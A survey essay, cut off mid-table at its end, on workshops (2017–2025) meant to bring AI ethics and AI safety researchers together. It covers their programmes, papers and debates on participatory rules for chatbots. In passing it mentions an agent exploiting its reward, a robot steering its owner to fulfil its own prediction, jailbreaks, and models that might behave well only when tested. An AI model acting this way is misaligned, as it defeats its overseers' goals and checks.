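The Future of Life Institute's *EVA Participant BIOS* (2017) has 33 entries, including Nick Bostrom, Shane Legg of DeepMind, the writer Sam Harris and a Buddhist monk who directed an ethics centre at MIT. Most of the ethicists were philosophers. Nobody on the list was known for measuring bias in real software, although bias and fairness were on the first session's agenda. The closest was probably Stephanie Dinkins, an artist who works with communities of colour and gave a talk on AI and social equity.

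Two of the organisers discussed the results in the Future of Life Institute's *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry* (2018). Perry said the participants could not agree even on the minimal conditions for safely deploying artificial general intelligence. Chita-Tegmark recalled a roboticist who wanted the ethicists simply to say what to build into the system. The ethicists wanted the engineers to explain what ethical problems they thought they had. The roboticist's request was natural for an engineer, but ethicists could meet it only if they agreed on an answer.

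The two organisers also disagreed mildly about how the fields relate. Perry thought AI ethics was mainly concerned with the next ten years or so, and value alignment was a broader project lasting decades. Chita-Tegmark replied that this depends on the definition of alignment, and that getting a machine to adopt someone's values is not enough, because people often know what they value and still fail to act on it.

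The workshop was supposed to generate a collection of research problems that need several disciplines, but two months later Perry had no specific next step in mind. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Value Alignment Research Landscape*, an interactive map that connects technical research with ethics and governance, looks like such a collection, but it probably didn't come from the workshop. The map's companion document was last edited in January 2017, according to the forum post *Updates on FLI's Value Aligment Map*.

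### The NeurIPS workshop of 2018

On 7 December 2018, the NeurIPS conference in Montreal hosted the Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI. Its nine organisers included Edward Felten, who co-chaired the Partnership on AI's fairness group. The call for papers, NeurIPS's *NIPS Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI* (2018), invited work on theory, tools and policy. The call did not mention AI safety, although the workshop's title was broad enough to cover it.

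The programme in NeurIPS's *NIPS 2018 Workshop book* (2018) is almost entirely about fairness, explanation and accountability. Jon Kleinberg of Cornell showed that preferring simple ranking rules, which are easier to explain, can affect equity for disadvantaged groups. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft used interviews with 35 people who build machine learning systems, and a survey of 267 more, to describe where academic work on fairness failed to meet their needs. Roel Dobbe warned that companies were marketing poorly validated fairness tools as a quick fix. He preferred to use such tools for diagnosis, alongside a broader assessment of what a system does where it is used.

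The organisers described their event as a complement to the fairness workshop that Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas had started in 2014, and thought the community had more than two days' worth of material to discuss. The workshop gave AI ethics a second day at the conference, but that hardly made it a forum for both ethics and safety researchers. Authors presented short papers, which the organisers asked them to post online and allowed them to publish elsewhere. The call described the workshop as the "1st", but it seems not to have been held again.

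### Safe ML and its three headings

The Safe ML workshop was a more deliberate attempt to join two communities. It took place on 6 May 2019 at the machine learning conference ICLR in New Orleans and drew about 100 people. Viktoriya Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind who had also spoken in Long Beach, was one of the organisers. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) lists bringing together researchers on near-term and long-term safety as one of the main goals.

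The organisers divided the subject under three headings, which ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* credits to a 2018 article by Pedro Ortega and colleagues. Krakovna counted the 35 accepted papers by topic rather than by heading, so the last column below is a rough sorting based on those counts and the summaries of the long-term papers.

| Heading | Meaning | Topics | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Defining what the system is for | Reward hacking, side effects, preference learning, fairness | About 4 |
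| Robustness | Designing it to withstand disturbances | Adaptation, verification, worst-case performance, safe exploration | About 24 |
| Assurance | Monitoring, understanding and controlling what it does | Interpretability, monitoring, privacy, interruptibility | About 6 |

One further paper, on regulation, fits none of the headings.

Unfairness can be grouped with reward hacking because biased software, like the boat in the lagoon, may achieve its stated goal without achieving the intended one. If a company trains software to predict which applicants its prejudiced managers would have hired, the software can do exactly what the company asked and still reject good candidates because of their race.

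Not all fairness problems are specification problems, though. If software misreads the faces of people who rarely appear in its training data, the goal may be fine and the problem is robustness. If a vendor keeps the calculation behind a risk score secret, as Northpointe did with COMPAS, the problem for outsiders is assurance. The scheme also assumes that somebody is entitled to write the specification.

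### What Safe ML's participants worked on

The scheme included fairness, but few fairness researchers took part. Krakovna classed five of the papers as long-term safety and the other 30 as near-term. Fourteen of those 30 were on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. Five were on interpretability and only two on fairness. Krakovna explained that half of the near-term submissions had been on adversarial examples, so the imbalance came from who submitted.

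The list of *Accepted papers* supports a slightly higher count. Besides a method for generating fairer datasets and a measure of how unequally a model's errors fall on different groups, it includes a paper on recourse, meaning what people can do to get a different decision from an automated system, for example on a loan or a welfare claim. But none of the six main talks was on fairness. The closest was by Cynthia Rudin, who argued that a model people can understand need not be less accurate. If she is right, courts have much less reason to accept opaque risk scores. Five months earlier, Rich Caruana had told the Montreal workshop that developers often have to choose between accuracy and a model people can understand.

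The long-term papers were also more relevant to ethics researchers than their titles suggest. David Krueger and colleagues studied systems with an incentive to change the situation they are supposed to predict. In their example, a household robot has to predict whether its owner will want coffee, and makes the task easier by waking the owner early. Critics of predictive policing worry about a similar loop, in which software sends officers to a neighbourhood, the officers record more crime there, and the new records appear to confirm the prediction. The policing software need not have any incentive to cause this, but in both cases the system helps to make its own prediction come true.

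One panel discussed overlaps between research areas. Its main conclusion was that better interpretability would help with every safety problem, much as Dan Weld had argued after Asilomar. The panel also thought reward hacking resembles an adversarial example, since the agent finds an input on which its reward function gives the wrong answer. But it warned that similar problems may need different solutions. For example, a bank can compare error rates across the groups it has listed, but that method is of little use to a robot designer who cannot list everything the robot should leave alone.

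Members of a second panel, on priorities, wanted more realistic tests of adversarial attacks, better cybersecurity, and complex environments for testing value alignment, such as a Minecraft world where an agent must build without touching existing structures. They also wanted social scientists to have more say in how researchers define fairness mathematically.

### Minding the Gap

Social scientists were much better represented seven months later at "Minding the Gap: Between Fairness and Ethics", held on 13 December 2019 at NeurIPS in Vancouver. Its six organisers included the computer scientists Risi Kondor and Manfred Warmuth and the anthropologist Emanuel Moss. The organisers thought people working on fairness, ethics and safety misunderstood one another partly because they used the same words to mean different things. They wanted to replace each field's stock example, such as the trolley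 problem in ethics or the paperclip-making superintelligence in safety, with real cases.

The day consisted mostly of panels. In the first, Yoshua Bengio, Dobbe, Madeleine Elish, Joshua Kroll and Jacob Metcalf discussed the question NeurIPS had announced, whether ethics, fairness and safety are compatible. Later panels covered how to detect harm, who is responsible for it, global effects and solutions. Mona Sloane also interviewed Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute.

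Some speakers had direct experience of the systems under discussion. Jacob Snow, a lawyer at the ACLU, had written up its test of Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software. Fabian Rogers, who had opposed his landlord's plan to install face recognition in his Brooklyn building, joined the closing panel described in NeurIPS's *Solutions* (2019). That panel assumed that no step would be fully sufficient and asked which technical, social and legal measures were still worth taking.

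AI safety was the least represented of the three fields at the workshop, and the title didn't mention it. Bengio had signed the Asilomar principles but was not yet mainly a safety researcher, and the programme included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. In *Team Arthur at NeurIPS-19*, a blog post from a company whose co-founder spoke on one panel, Dickerson (2019) recalls many participants from outside machine learning. Dickerson describes discussions of a gap within AI ethics, between standard mathematical definitions of fairness and what practitioners could use in their jobs, rather than the gap between ethics and safety.

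### One panellist's answer

NeurIPS listed the first panel among its 2019 videos, but there seems to be no written summary of the five panellists' conclusions. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019), a paper from the month before the panel, is the best guide to any of their views. It argues that researchers on existential risk and researchers on fairness were both concluding that no formula can fully capture safety or fairness. Some safety researchers had accepted that mistakes in a reward function are unavoidable and that outside institutions must help to correct them. Fairness researchers had found that mathematical definitions of fairness involve trade-offs, so choosing among them is a moral decision.

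Dobbe and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the ACLU's test of Amazon's Rekognition software. The ACLU used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with arrest photographs, and 40 percent of the members it wrongly matched were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the software to accept weaker matches than the company recommended for such a serious use. Both sides said they wanted to protect people, but Amazon meant that the product worked as its customers had agreed, while the ACLU meant that it should not endanger the public.

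More accurate software would not settle that disagreement. Dobbe and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a "hard choice", in which two options differ greatly in kind and neither is better overall. Calculation cannot decide such a choice, so they want developers to give the people affected a way to object during design, training and deployment. On this view, ethics and safety are compatible because neither can settle hard choices by calculation. A safety researcher might reply that public deliberation does not tell an engineer how to stop a system from gaming whatever goal the public agrees on. This seems right, so both kinds of work are necessary.

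### Comparing the two designs

The two workshops of 2019 would have treated the Rekognition dispute very differently. Safe ML's headings would have divided it into technical problems, with unequal errors under specification, poor results on unfamiliar photographs under robustness, and customers' use of the wrong setting under monitoring. Researchers can make progress on each of these without agreeing about politics, but none of the headings covers the view that the police should not have the software at all. A civil liberties lawyer or a tenant could argue for that view at Minding the Gap, though a machine learning researcher who agreed might have left without a problem to work on.

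Safe ML was better designed to produce research, while Minding the Gap was better designed to include people who would never submit a paper to ICLR. Neither workshop attracted many people from both communities. A shared taxonomy does little to attract researchers who already have their own conference, as fairness researchers did from 2018, and a panel on whether three fields are compatible needs someone from each field.

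A few people connected the two events. Kroll reviewed papers for Safe ML before joining the compatibility panel. Been Kim, a Google researcher who works on interpretability, co-wrote the paper on recourse and spoke at Minding the Gap about responsibility. Barocas and the safety researcher Paul Christiano both reviewed papers for Safe ML, so its reviewers were more mixed than its papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later recommended "critical bridging", in which the two communities concentrate on problems they share. Interpretability was the obvious shared problem to choose in 2019, since Safe ML's panel had endorsed it and speakers at both workshops worked on it. A workshop on it alone, with Rudin, Krueger and Snow on the same panel, might have achieved more than either workshop did.

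### What the workshops left behind

None of the four workshops seems to have had a second edition under the same name, although NeurIPS returned to part of the subject in 2020 with a workshop on the broader impacts of research. They also don't seem to have produced a shared dataset or a lasting group. Safe ML left the most material, 35 papers that its organisers put online without formal proceedings.

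The paper with the clearest connection to later policy work fitted none of the headings. In it, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a "regulatory market". Clark also co-wrote the 2020 report on verifiable claims, which included the idea among its options for auditing.

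## The 2023 Stanford workshop on sociotechnical AI safety

On 16 and 17 November 2023, nearly four years after Minding the Gap, Stanford University held a workshop to bring AI safety and FATE researchers into conversation. Its subject was sociotechnical AI safety, which covers both a system and the people and institutions around it, such as the managers who rely on hiring software. The fullest account is *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), a report that two Stanford doctoral students published the following July.

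### Hosts and speakers

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society hosted the workshop with the MINT Lab, a research group at the Australian National University. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who leads the MINT Lab, organised it with Anne Newman of the McCoy Center and Vanessa Parli of HAI. Lazar and Alondra Nelson had already argued for sociotechnical safety in the journal *Science* (Lazar, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*). Nelson had been acting director of OSTP, the White House office that ran the 2016 workshops.

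The organisers of Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* wrote on the event page that they wanted to keep AI safety from becoming "narrowly technical" and to gather leading practitioners of a sociotechnical approach, and the speakers fit that description.

| Speaker | Affiliation | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Shazeda Ahmed | UCLA | The AI safety community |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT | Incomplete objectives and exclusion |
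| Marie-Therese Png | Oxford | Safety and geopolitics |
| Nahema Marchal, Iason Gabriel | Google DeepMind | Rules for chatbots from focus groups |
| Deep Ganguli | Anthropic | Rules for chatbots from an online public |
| Nathan Lambert | Allen Institute for AI | Weaknesses of training on human feedback |
| Shiri Dori-Hacohen | Connecticut | Measuring alignment at many scales |
| Mark Riedl | Georgia Tech | Community norms instead of values |
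| Shalaleh Rismani | Mila | Hazard analysis from safety engineering |
| Tegan Maharaj | Toronto | Simulations for finding neglected risks |
| Irene Solaiman | Hugging Face | Evaluating social impact |
| Rishi Bommasani | Stanford | Transparency of AI developers |

Four of the 13 speakers worked for AI companies. Hadfield-Menell had the clearest background in technical safety research, and no speaker represented OpenAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Few speakers would have agreed with a safety researcher who thought social questions were a distraction.

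### What happens to an omitted feature

Hadfield-Menell used a result from technical AI safety to argue for including more people. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a machine whose owner cares about several features of the world but gives it an objective that covers only some of them. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The owner always prefers more of each feature, and more of any feature uses up limited resources.
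- The objective rises with every feature it covers and ignores the rest.
- The machine keeps working until it has pushed the objective as high as possible.

They proved that if the world then settles into a fixed state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level. In a stronger theorem, the owner's welfare eventually falls below any given level. This theorem also requires that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

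As an example with invented numbers, suppose a video site has 100 places on its home page to divide between captioned and uncaptioned videos. The value of each type is the square root of its number of places, so each extra place adds less than the one before. The site starts with 80 captioned videos, and its software maximises only the value of the uncaptioned ones.

| Uncaptioned places | Captioned places | Value of uncaptioned | Value of captioned | Total |
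|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

An owner who cares about both types benefits at first, because the site had too few uncaptioned videos. The total peaks when the two types are evenly split and then falls, but the software continues until no captioned videos remain.

At Stanford, Hadfield-Menell kept the mathematics but had the features stand for the interests of different people. If deaf viewers care only about captioned videos and hearing viewers only about the others, the deaf viewers lose the benefit they already had, which falls from 8.9 to zero.

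The loss here is limited because a page cannot have fewer than zero captioned videos. Harm can be unlimited only if some feature can keep getting worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example of a recommendation system includes community well-being, which might be such a feature.

Some audience members questioned how well the model fits real systems and pointed out that the conclusion might not follow if the features are not independent. Suppose hearing viewers also enjoy captioned videos, and the software counts half the value of those videos as part of their satisfaction. It would then stop at 80 uncaptioned and 20 captioned videos. The deaf viewers would lose half their original benefit rather than all of it, so in this case the objection rules out the extreme conclusion but not the milder one. Reviewers had also questioned how the results apply to real-world settings, according to NeurIPS's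 summary of their comments, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020).

The new interpretation has another weakness. The owner in the original model eventually suffers, and so has a reason to correct the objective. With two groups, hearing viewers gain at every step, so a company that answers only to them has no reason to stop. The theorem shows that excluding a group can hurt it, but getting the company to care takes a moral argument or a law.

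Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed two remedies. The machine could leave the features its objective omits as they are, which is close to what the Partnership on AI's SafeLife benchmark tests. Or people could keep revising the objective, provided the machine doesn't change the world faster than they can react. On the video site, revising the objective well would mean asking deaf viewers what they need. Two of the other talks described ways to consult people whom developers usually leave out.

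### STELA's focus groups

Developers commonly adjust a chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare the chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to score well with that model. If the raters are unrepresentative, the chatbot learns the preferences of a narrow group. Developers can also write rules for raters or a model to apply, but someone still has to choose them.

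Marchal and Gabriel presented STELA, a Google DeepMind study that drew such rules from four groups with a history of marginalisation in the United States. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) recruited 44 people: 12 women, 12 Southeast Asian Americans, 11 African Americans and 9 Latino participants. They held two 90-minute video discussions for each group, which Valenzuela and Harding wrongly describe as in-person meetings.

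The study had four stages:

1. Experts listed kinds of offensive speech that each group faces, and the researchers used a language model to generate conversations on those themes. They chose ambiguous examples and avoided very toxic ones.
2. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's answers were, discussed them with a moderator, and rated them again.
3. Two researchers turned the comments into rules. When a participant said an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", they wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental.
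4. Outside experts checked that the rules were faithful to what participants had said.

In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship. The chatbot replies that after five years in industry the engineer no longer counts as underprivileged. A participant thought the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't judge and referred the engineer to someone who could.

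Bergman and colleagues compared the resulting list of 38 rules with the published rules for the chatbots Claude (Anthropic), Sparrow (DeepMind) and Llama 2 (Meta). Some rules belong to more than one category.

| Share of rules about | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Impartiality | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpfulness | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
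| Factual accuracy | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Respecting human rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

The participants cared much more about impartiality than the developers did. The low figure for harm is harder to interpret, because the researchers had removed the most harmful conversations beforehand. It is also hard to interpret why existential risk appears in Claude's rules but not in STELA's, because a discussion of offensive speech is unlikely to raise it.

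The workshop audience questioned whether a leading AI developer could make its own rules legitimate by running such a study, especially when its researchers wrote the final text. Some asked whether advocacy groups should have been present. Others asked why these four groups had been chosen rather than, for example, the white working class. Marchal and Gabriel accepted that it was debatable whether private companies should lead democratic projects.

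Bergman and colleagues also acknowledged the study's limits. Participants did not have to reach agreement, could not propose rules directly and never used the chatbot. The researchers did not establish whether a model that followed the 38 rules would cause less harm. STELA is therefore better evidence of what developers had overlooked than of how to govern a chatbot.

### Collective Constitutional AI

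Ganguli presented a larger experiment that did train a model. In Constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, a language model judges which of two answers better fits a written list of principles, called a constitution, and those judgements guide further training. Anthropic's researchers had chosen the principles themselves, so Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the public for a different list.

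For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add statements of their own. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, which left 275. They also removed statements their training method couldn't put into effect, such as one that AI should report illegal activity. A chatbot of the time couldn't have done this, but an agent that sends emails could, so someone now has to decide whether it should.

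To select principles, the researchers sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The cut-off was about 0.72. Suppose 95 percent of a group of 650 people support a statement, but only 70 percent of a group of 350 do. Overall, 86 percent of people support the statement, but its score is 0.67, so it fails. This protects a smaller group better than a simple vote would.

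The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would have 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities.

They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3 percent for the public version and 72.4 for Anthropic's version) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). Human raters found little difference in helpfulness but slightly favoured Anthropic's version on harmlessness. The public version showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give it enough information. Valenzuela and Harding described the differences as relatively small.

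The public version also reflected Americans' political opinions less well, by two or three percentage points across the political spectrum. This probably happened because it more often declined to give an opinion, since the public had asked for an impartial chatbot.

### Does consensus favour the majority?

The audience's main objection to Ganguli's project was that keeping only widely accepted rules may favour majority views. One person feared this would reinforce the model's existing "liberal bias". Others asked whether people who disagree should have separate constitutions and models. Ganguli welcomed the criticism. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) later made the similar point that the process involves a kind of majority rule.

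The scoring method partly answers the objection, because either group can block a statement that most people like. But a small group cannot get its own rule adopted. If everyone in the smaller group wants a rule and 60 percent of the larger group agrees, the score is only 0.60. A minority spread across both groups cannot reliably block anything either. Huang and colleagues did not break down the votes by demographic group, for privacy reasons, so their results don't show whether any particular minority disliked the constitution.

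The experiment gives little sign that minorities or conservatives did badly. The principle on disability passed, and bias related to disability fell by a comparatively large amount. The public version did not move measurably toward any political group relative to the others.

A more basic gap is that Huang and colleagues did not measure how far such a model obeys a particular principle. According to *C3AI* (2025), no one else had done so by early 2025. Participants could vote for a rule but had no good way to check whether the model followed it. Some people at Stanford wanted something closer to real constitutional politics, in which citizens can go to court or protest after the text is final.

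Lambert also questioned human feedback in general, because the method assumes that people's preferences are stable, don't depend on context and can be added together. Companies keep most of the models that predict these preferences secret, so outsiders can't easily test the assumptions. Many participants thought any consultation at this stage comes too late, because the model has already absorbed biases from its original training data.

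Still, a few dozen people in discussion groups and a thousand people voting online both wanted more impartiality than Anthropic's constitution required. That agreement between the two consultations is more persuasive than either result alone, but it only covers Americans.

### The case for global participation

Png argued that AI safety needs participation from people around the world. A few companies and governments hold most of the power over AI, while the industry depends on international supply chains for hardware and on cheap labour from poorer countries. People in those countries rarely help to assess the systems. Png thought this affects even what is defined as a risk, because powerful organisations decide which harms count. For example, a focus group on how chatbots behave would not reveal that the people who label the training data are badly paid.

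Png therefore wanted affected communities to help design and govern AI and to state their own goals for it, rather than have developers assume that everyone wants the same things from it. But she acknowledged that countries that depend on foreign companies have a weak bargaining position, and that a community can take part in decisions and still be exploited.

The discussion did not settle who should take part. Current users are a poor choice because a system can affect communities that don't yet have access to it. It is also unclear who can speak for people with little political power in their own countries, and long consultations can delay help for those who need it now. Png's diagnosis was stronger than her remedy, which lacked a procedure for choosing representatives, so a company could select those most likely to agree with it.

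### Safety engineering for social harms

Rismani's talk offered the most practical way to combine the fields, a safety engineering method called System Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts first identify the losses people want to prevent. They then map who or what controls each part of a system, look for control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how they might happen. For software that screens benefit claims, the loss might be that an eligible family gets no money. An unsafe action would be an automatic rejection that no official reviews, and one cause might be a daily quota for processing claims.

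An ethics researcher can identify the losses and an engineer can trace their causes, without either adopting the other's priorities. But the method assumes that people already know which losses matter and have some control over the system. Participants doubted that it would work as well for chatbots, because their inputs and outputs are open-ended. It could also hide a loss that nobody thought to list, which is the same problem Hadfield-Menell described.

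### What followed

Lazar and other participants were already planning related events, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*. Several meetings followed, though most had other organisers. Three weeks later, Lambert and Saffron Huang, the first author of the Anthropic study, attended a workshop in Berkeley on how to combine the preferences of many people (SC4AI'23, *Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety 2023*). In June 2024 the Anthropic study appeared at FAccT, the main AI ethics conference, where Andrew Smart and colleagues led a session on what sociotechnical safety means (MINT Lab, *What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?*). A 2025 workshop in Yokohama, STAIG@CHI'25, aimed to draft a research agenda for sociotechnical governance.

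*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, was the closest thing to a joint programme. Its 15 proposals included better support for whistleblowers, studies of AI accidents in their social context, and tests of the models that predict human preferences. Most of the discussion behind it took place at a different event, a 2023 workshop of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Lambert was the only one of the agenda's 14 authors who had spoken at Stanford. Two others, Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, had taken part in Safe ML in 2019.

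Lazar continued to address both communities. In 2024 he spoke at a NeurIPS workshop on fairness and was due to speak at an Australian forum on AI safety, according to his lab, MINT. The lab received $480,000 from the Survival and Flourishing donor-advised fund for sociotechnical safety. It describes that work as focused on direct risks from systems that operate without immediate human supervision, which is a narrower scope than the Stanford programme had.

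People also used the word "sociotechnical" for different projects. Weidinger (2023), of Google DeepMind, applied it to evaluations that cover what a model can do, how people use the system, and how it affects society. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, used it in explaining that companies underinvest in preventing human extinction because safety is expensive and its benefits go to everyone. Both projects look beyond the technology, but a researcher could work on either one without needing the other.

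By 2026 several lines of work shared the label "sociotechnical safety", but they did not form a single programme. *Studying People to Study AI*, published in August 2026, still treated safety and ethics as two fields that some scholars were trying to bring together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify papers from both fields and found that 95.4 percent did not engage with the other field. Only 59 of more than 3,500 papers counted as critical bridging. The papers date from 2018 to July 2025, so they are a poor test of what one workshop changed, but they do show how little joint work there was to build on.

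## Responsible language-model workshops at machine learning conferences, 2022 to 2025

A month after the Stanford meeting, on 16 December 2023, the first workshop on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) was held at the NeurIPS conference in New Orleans. It attracted both communities much more successfully than the 2019 workshops had, probably mainly because both were studying language models by 2023. Nearly a quarter of the papers at SoLaR were about fairness and about as many were clearly about safety, whereas only two or three of the 35 papers at Safe ML in 2019 had been about fairness.

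### How language models changed the meeting ground

COMPAS, a courtroom risk score, and OpenAI's boat-racing agent had almost nothing in common as software. ProPublica needed arrest records and court files to show that COMPAS was unfair, while OpenAI needed to watch the game to show that the agent was cheating. People who were good at one kind of work had little reason to learn the other.

A chatbot can repeat a racial stereotype, explain how to launder money and, if it runs as an agent, do things its user never wanted. Developers use much the same training and tests to try to prevent and detect all three problems. The training is usually based on people's ratings of the chatbot's answers. The papers accepted at SoLaR in its first two years show how much these methods overlap.

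| Method | Applied to present harms | Applied to misuse or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Training on people's preferences | Capturing the preferences of different people | Preventing reward hacking |
| Searching automatically for prompts that make a model fail | Finding prompts that produce toxic answers | Finding jailbreaks |
| Examining a model's internal parts | Finding out how training reduces toxic language | Finding the parts that matter when a model lies |
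| Unlearning, or making a model forget something | Checking whether forgetting makes a model less fair | Removing harmful behaviour |
| Benchmarks | Measuring gender bias | Measuring whether a model knows it is being tested |

For both benchmarks in the last row, researchers wrote questions, ran them on a range of models and compared the answers with a baseline, so either team could have reviewed the other's paper. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* excluded sentences with strong gender associations and found that more than 20 models still clearly favoured one gender in about 60 to 95 percent of the rest. *Towards a Situational Awareness Benchmark for LLMs* tested whether models could recognise, for example, that a text probably came from a test rather than from ordinary use, and only the most capable models did better than chance. A model that can recognise this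 might behave well only when somebody is checking.

Sometimes one procedure serves both purposes. *Prompt Risk Control* presents a method for choosing a chatbot's standing instructions. A developer who picks the instructions with the best average results may overlook rare but terrible answers. The method calculates an upper limit on some measure of harm, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, and the developer rejects any instructions whose limit is too high. The measure can be the quality of the worst answers or the gap in quality between groups of users, and the mathematics is largely the same for both.

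Shared methods also make conflicts between goals easier to find. *FairSISA* examined a popular unlearning technique in which developers split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models. To make the system forget a record, they retrain only the model trained on it. The technique can make the combined system less fair. A researcher who tested only whether the system had forgotten the record would have missed this. The paper proposes a correction to the combined system's outputs.

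### Three editions of SoLaR

The 12 organisers of the first SoLaR workshop came from both AI ethics and AI safety. David Krueger had presented a safety paper at Safe ML in 2019, Samuel Bowman worked on alignment at Anthropic, and Su Lin Blodgett studied bias in language technology. According to NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023), they wanted to promote "fairness, equity, accountability, transparency, and safety" and invited work from philosophy, law and policy.

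Half of the organisers stayed for the next edition. Yejin Choi, who had given a talk in 2023, and Maarten Sap joined the team. NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024) made the aim more explicit, naming the AI safety and FATE communities as two groups that the organisers hoped to get talking to each other. In 2025 the workshop moved to the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), as SoLaR (2025) announced.

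| Edition | Place and date | Invited speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | NeurIPS, New Orleans, 16 December | Diyi Yang, Deborah Raji, Anton Korinek, Yejin Choi, Andy Zou, Owain Evans |
| 2024 | NeurIPS, Vancouver, 14 December | Been Kim, Zico Kolter, Rida Qadri, Peter Henderson, Hannah Rose Kirk |
| 2025 | COLM, Montreal, 10 October | Yulia Tsvetkov, David Duvenaud, Golnoosh Farnadi |

Each year's list of speakers mixed ethics and safety. In 2023 Raji, who had worked on the Partnership on AI's documentation project, spoke about evaluating harms in the real world, and Zou spoke about jailbreaks that work on many models. In 2025 Duvenaud spoke about how states and institutions might seek power after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. That year's list also included Farnadi, who is known for research on fairness. The title of Tsvetkov's talk covered both the safety and the ethics of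 AI agents in health care.

The calls for papers changed little. SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2024) asked for anonymous papers of up to five pages on subjects that included bias, privacy, safety, auditing, explanation and under-served languages. At least two reviewers read each paper, and there were no formal proceedings, so authors could publish the same work elsewhere. The organisers encouraged a statement on social impact but did not require one. Their reading list included *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known ethics critique of large language models, and a mathematical paper on reward hacking.

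Submissions went into a technical track or a sociotechnical one, each with its own reviewers. SoLaR's *Submission Guide* (2025) kept this arrangement and advised authors that a paper suitable for FAccT would also suit the sociotechnical track. Unlike the Partnership on AI's separate working groups, the tracks were divided by method, so the same pool of technical reviewers handled experiments on gender bias and experiments on jailbreaks. The arrangement also kept philosophers' and lawyers' papers away from reviewers who expected an experiment. However, it meant that a machine learning researcher could review for SoLaR without ever reading the qualitative work in which ethics researchers question whether a system should exist.

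SoLaR moved to COLM, a smaller and more specialised conference. COLM's *Call for Workshops* (2025) favoured proposals that would build new communities, which suited SoLaR. COLM drew over a thousand researchers, and its main programme covered some of the same topics as the workshop. CNTR's *Imagining Dystopias* (2025), from a technology and society centre at Brown University, describes a talk at COLM by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic on whether language models are worth their harms and risks. He discussed both current harms and future risks.

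Most of the audience may have expected very powerful AI. In CNTR's *We Can't Lose Focus!* (2025), a researcher recalls a speaker at the conference asking a full room who thought AI would not replace all the important economic parts of society. Only the researcher raised a hand. One show of hands is weak evidence, but a critic of such predictions might have felt outnumbered.

SoLaR's 2025 website lists no sponsor or prize money. A workshop like this also has to win a place at a conference each year, and others can take up its subject. After SoLaR left NeurIPS, another workshop there, ResponsibleFM (2025), covered nearly the same subjects. It was held in Mexico City and listed its concerns as fairness, accountability, transparency and safety. One of its main speakers was Aylin Caliskan (*Keynote — Aylin Caliskan*, 2025), who had written the 2017 paper on human prejudices in language software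 with Joanna Bryson and another colleague.

### What the papers were about

SoLaR accepted 60 papers in 2023 and 71 in 2024. To see whether the workshop drifted between those years, the table below sorts them by title, using the following rule:

- **Fairness and social harm:** the title refers to bias, stereotypes, toxic speech, privacy, the representation of different groups, cultures or languages, or effects on a profession such as journalism.
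- **Safety and alignment:** the title refers to alignment or training on human preferences, jailbreaks and other attacks (except on privacy), misuse, dishonest or manipulative behaviour, advanced or hidden capabilities, or the testing of autonomous agents. Titles that name safety itself also count.
- **Both:** the title refers to something from each list.
- **Neither:** everything else, such as hallucination, watermarks, general regulation, and interpretability with no stated purpose.

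| Category | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and social harm | 14 (23%) | 15 (21%) |
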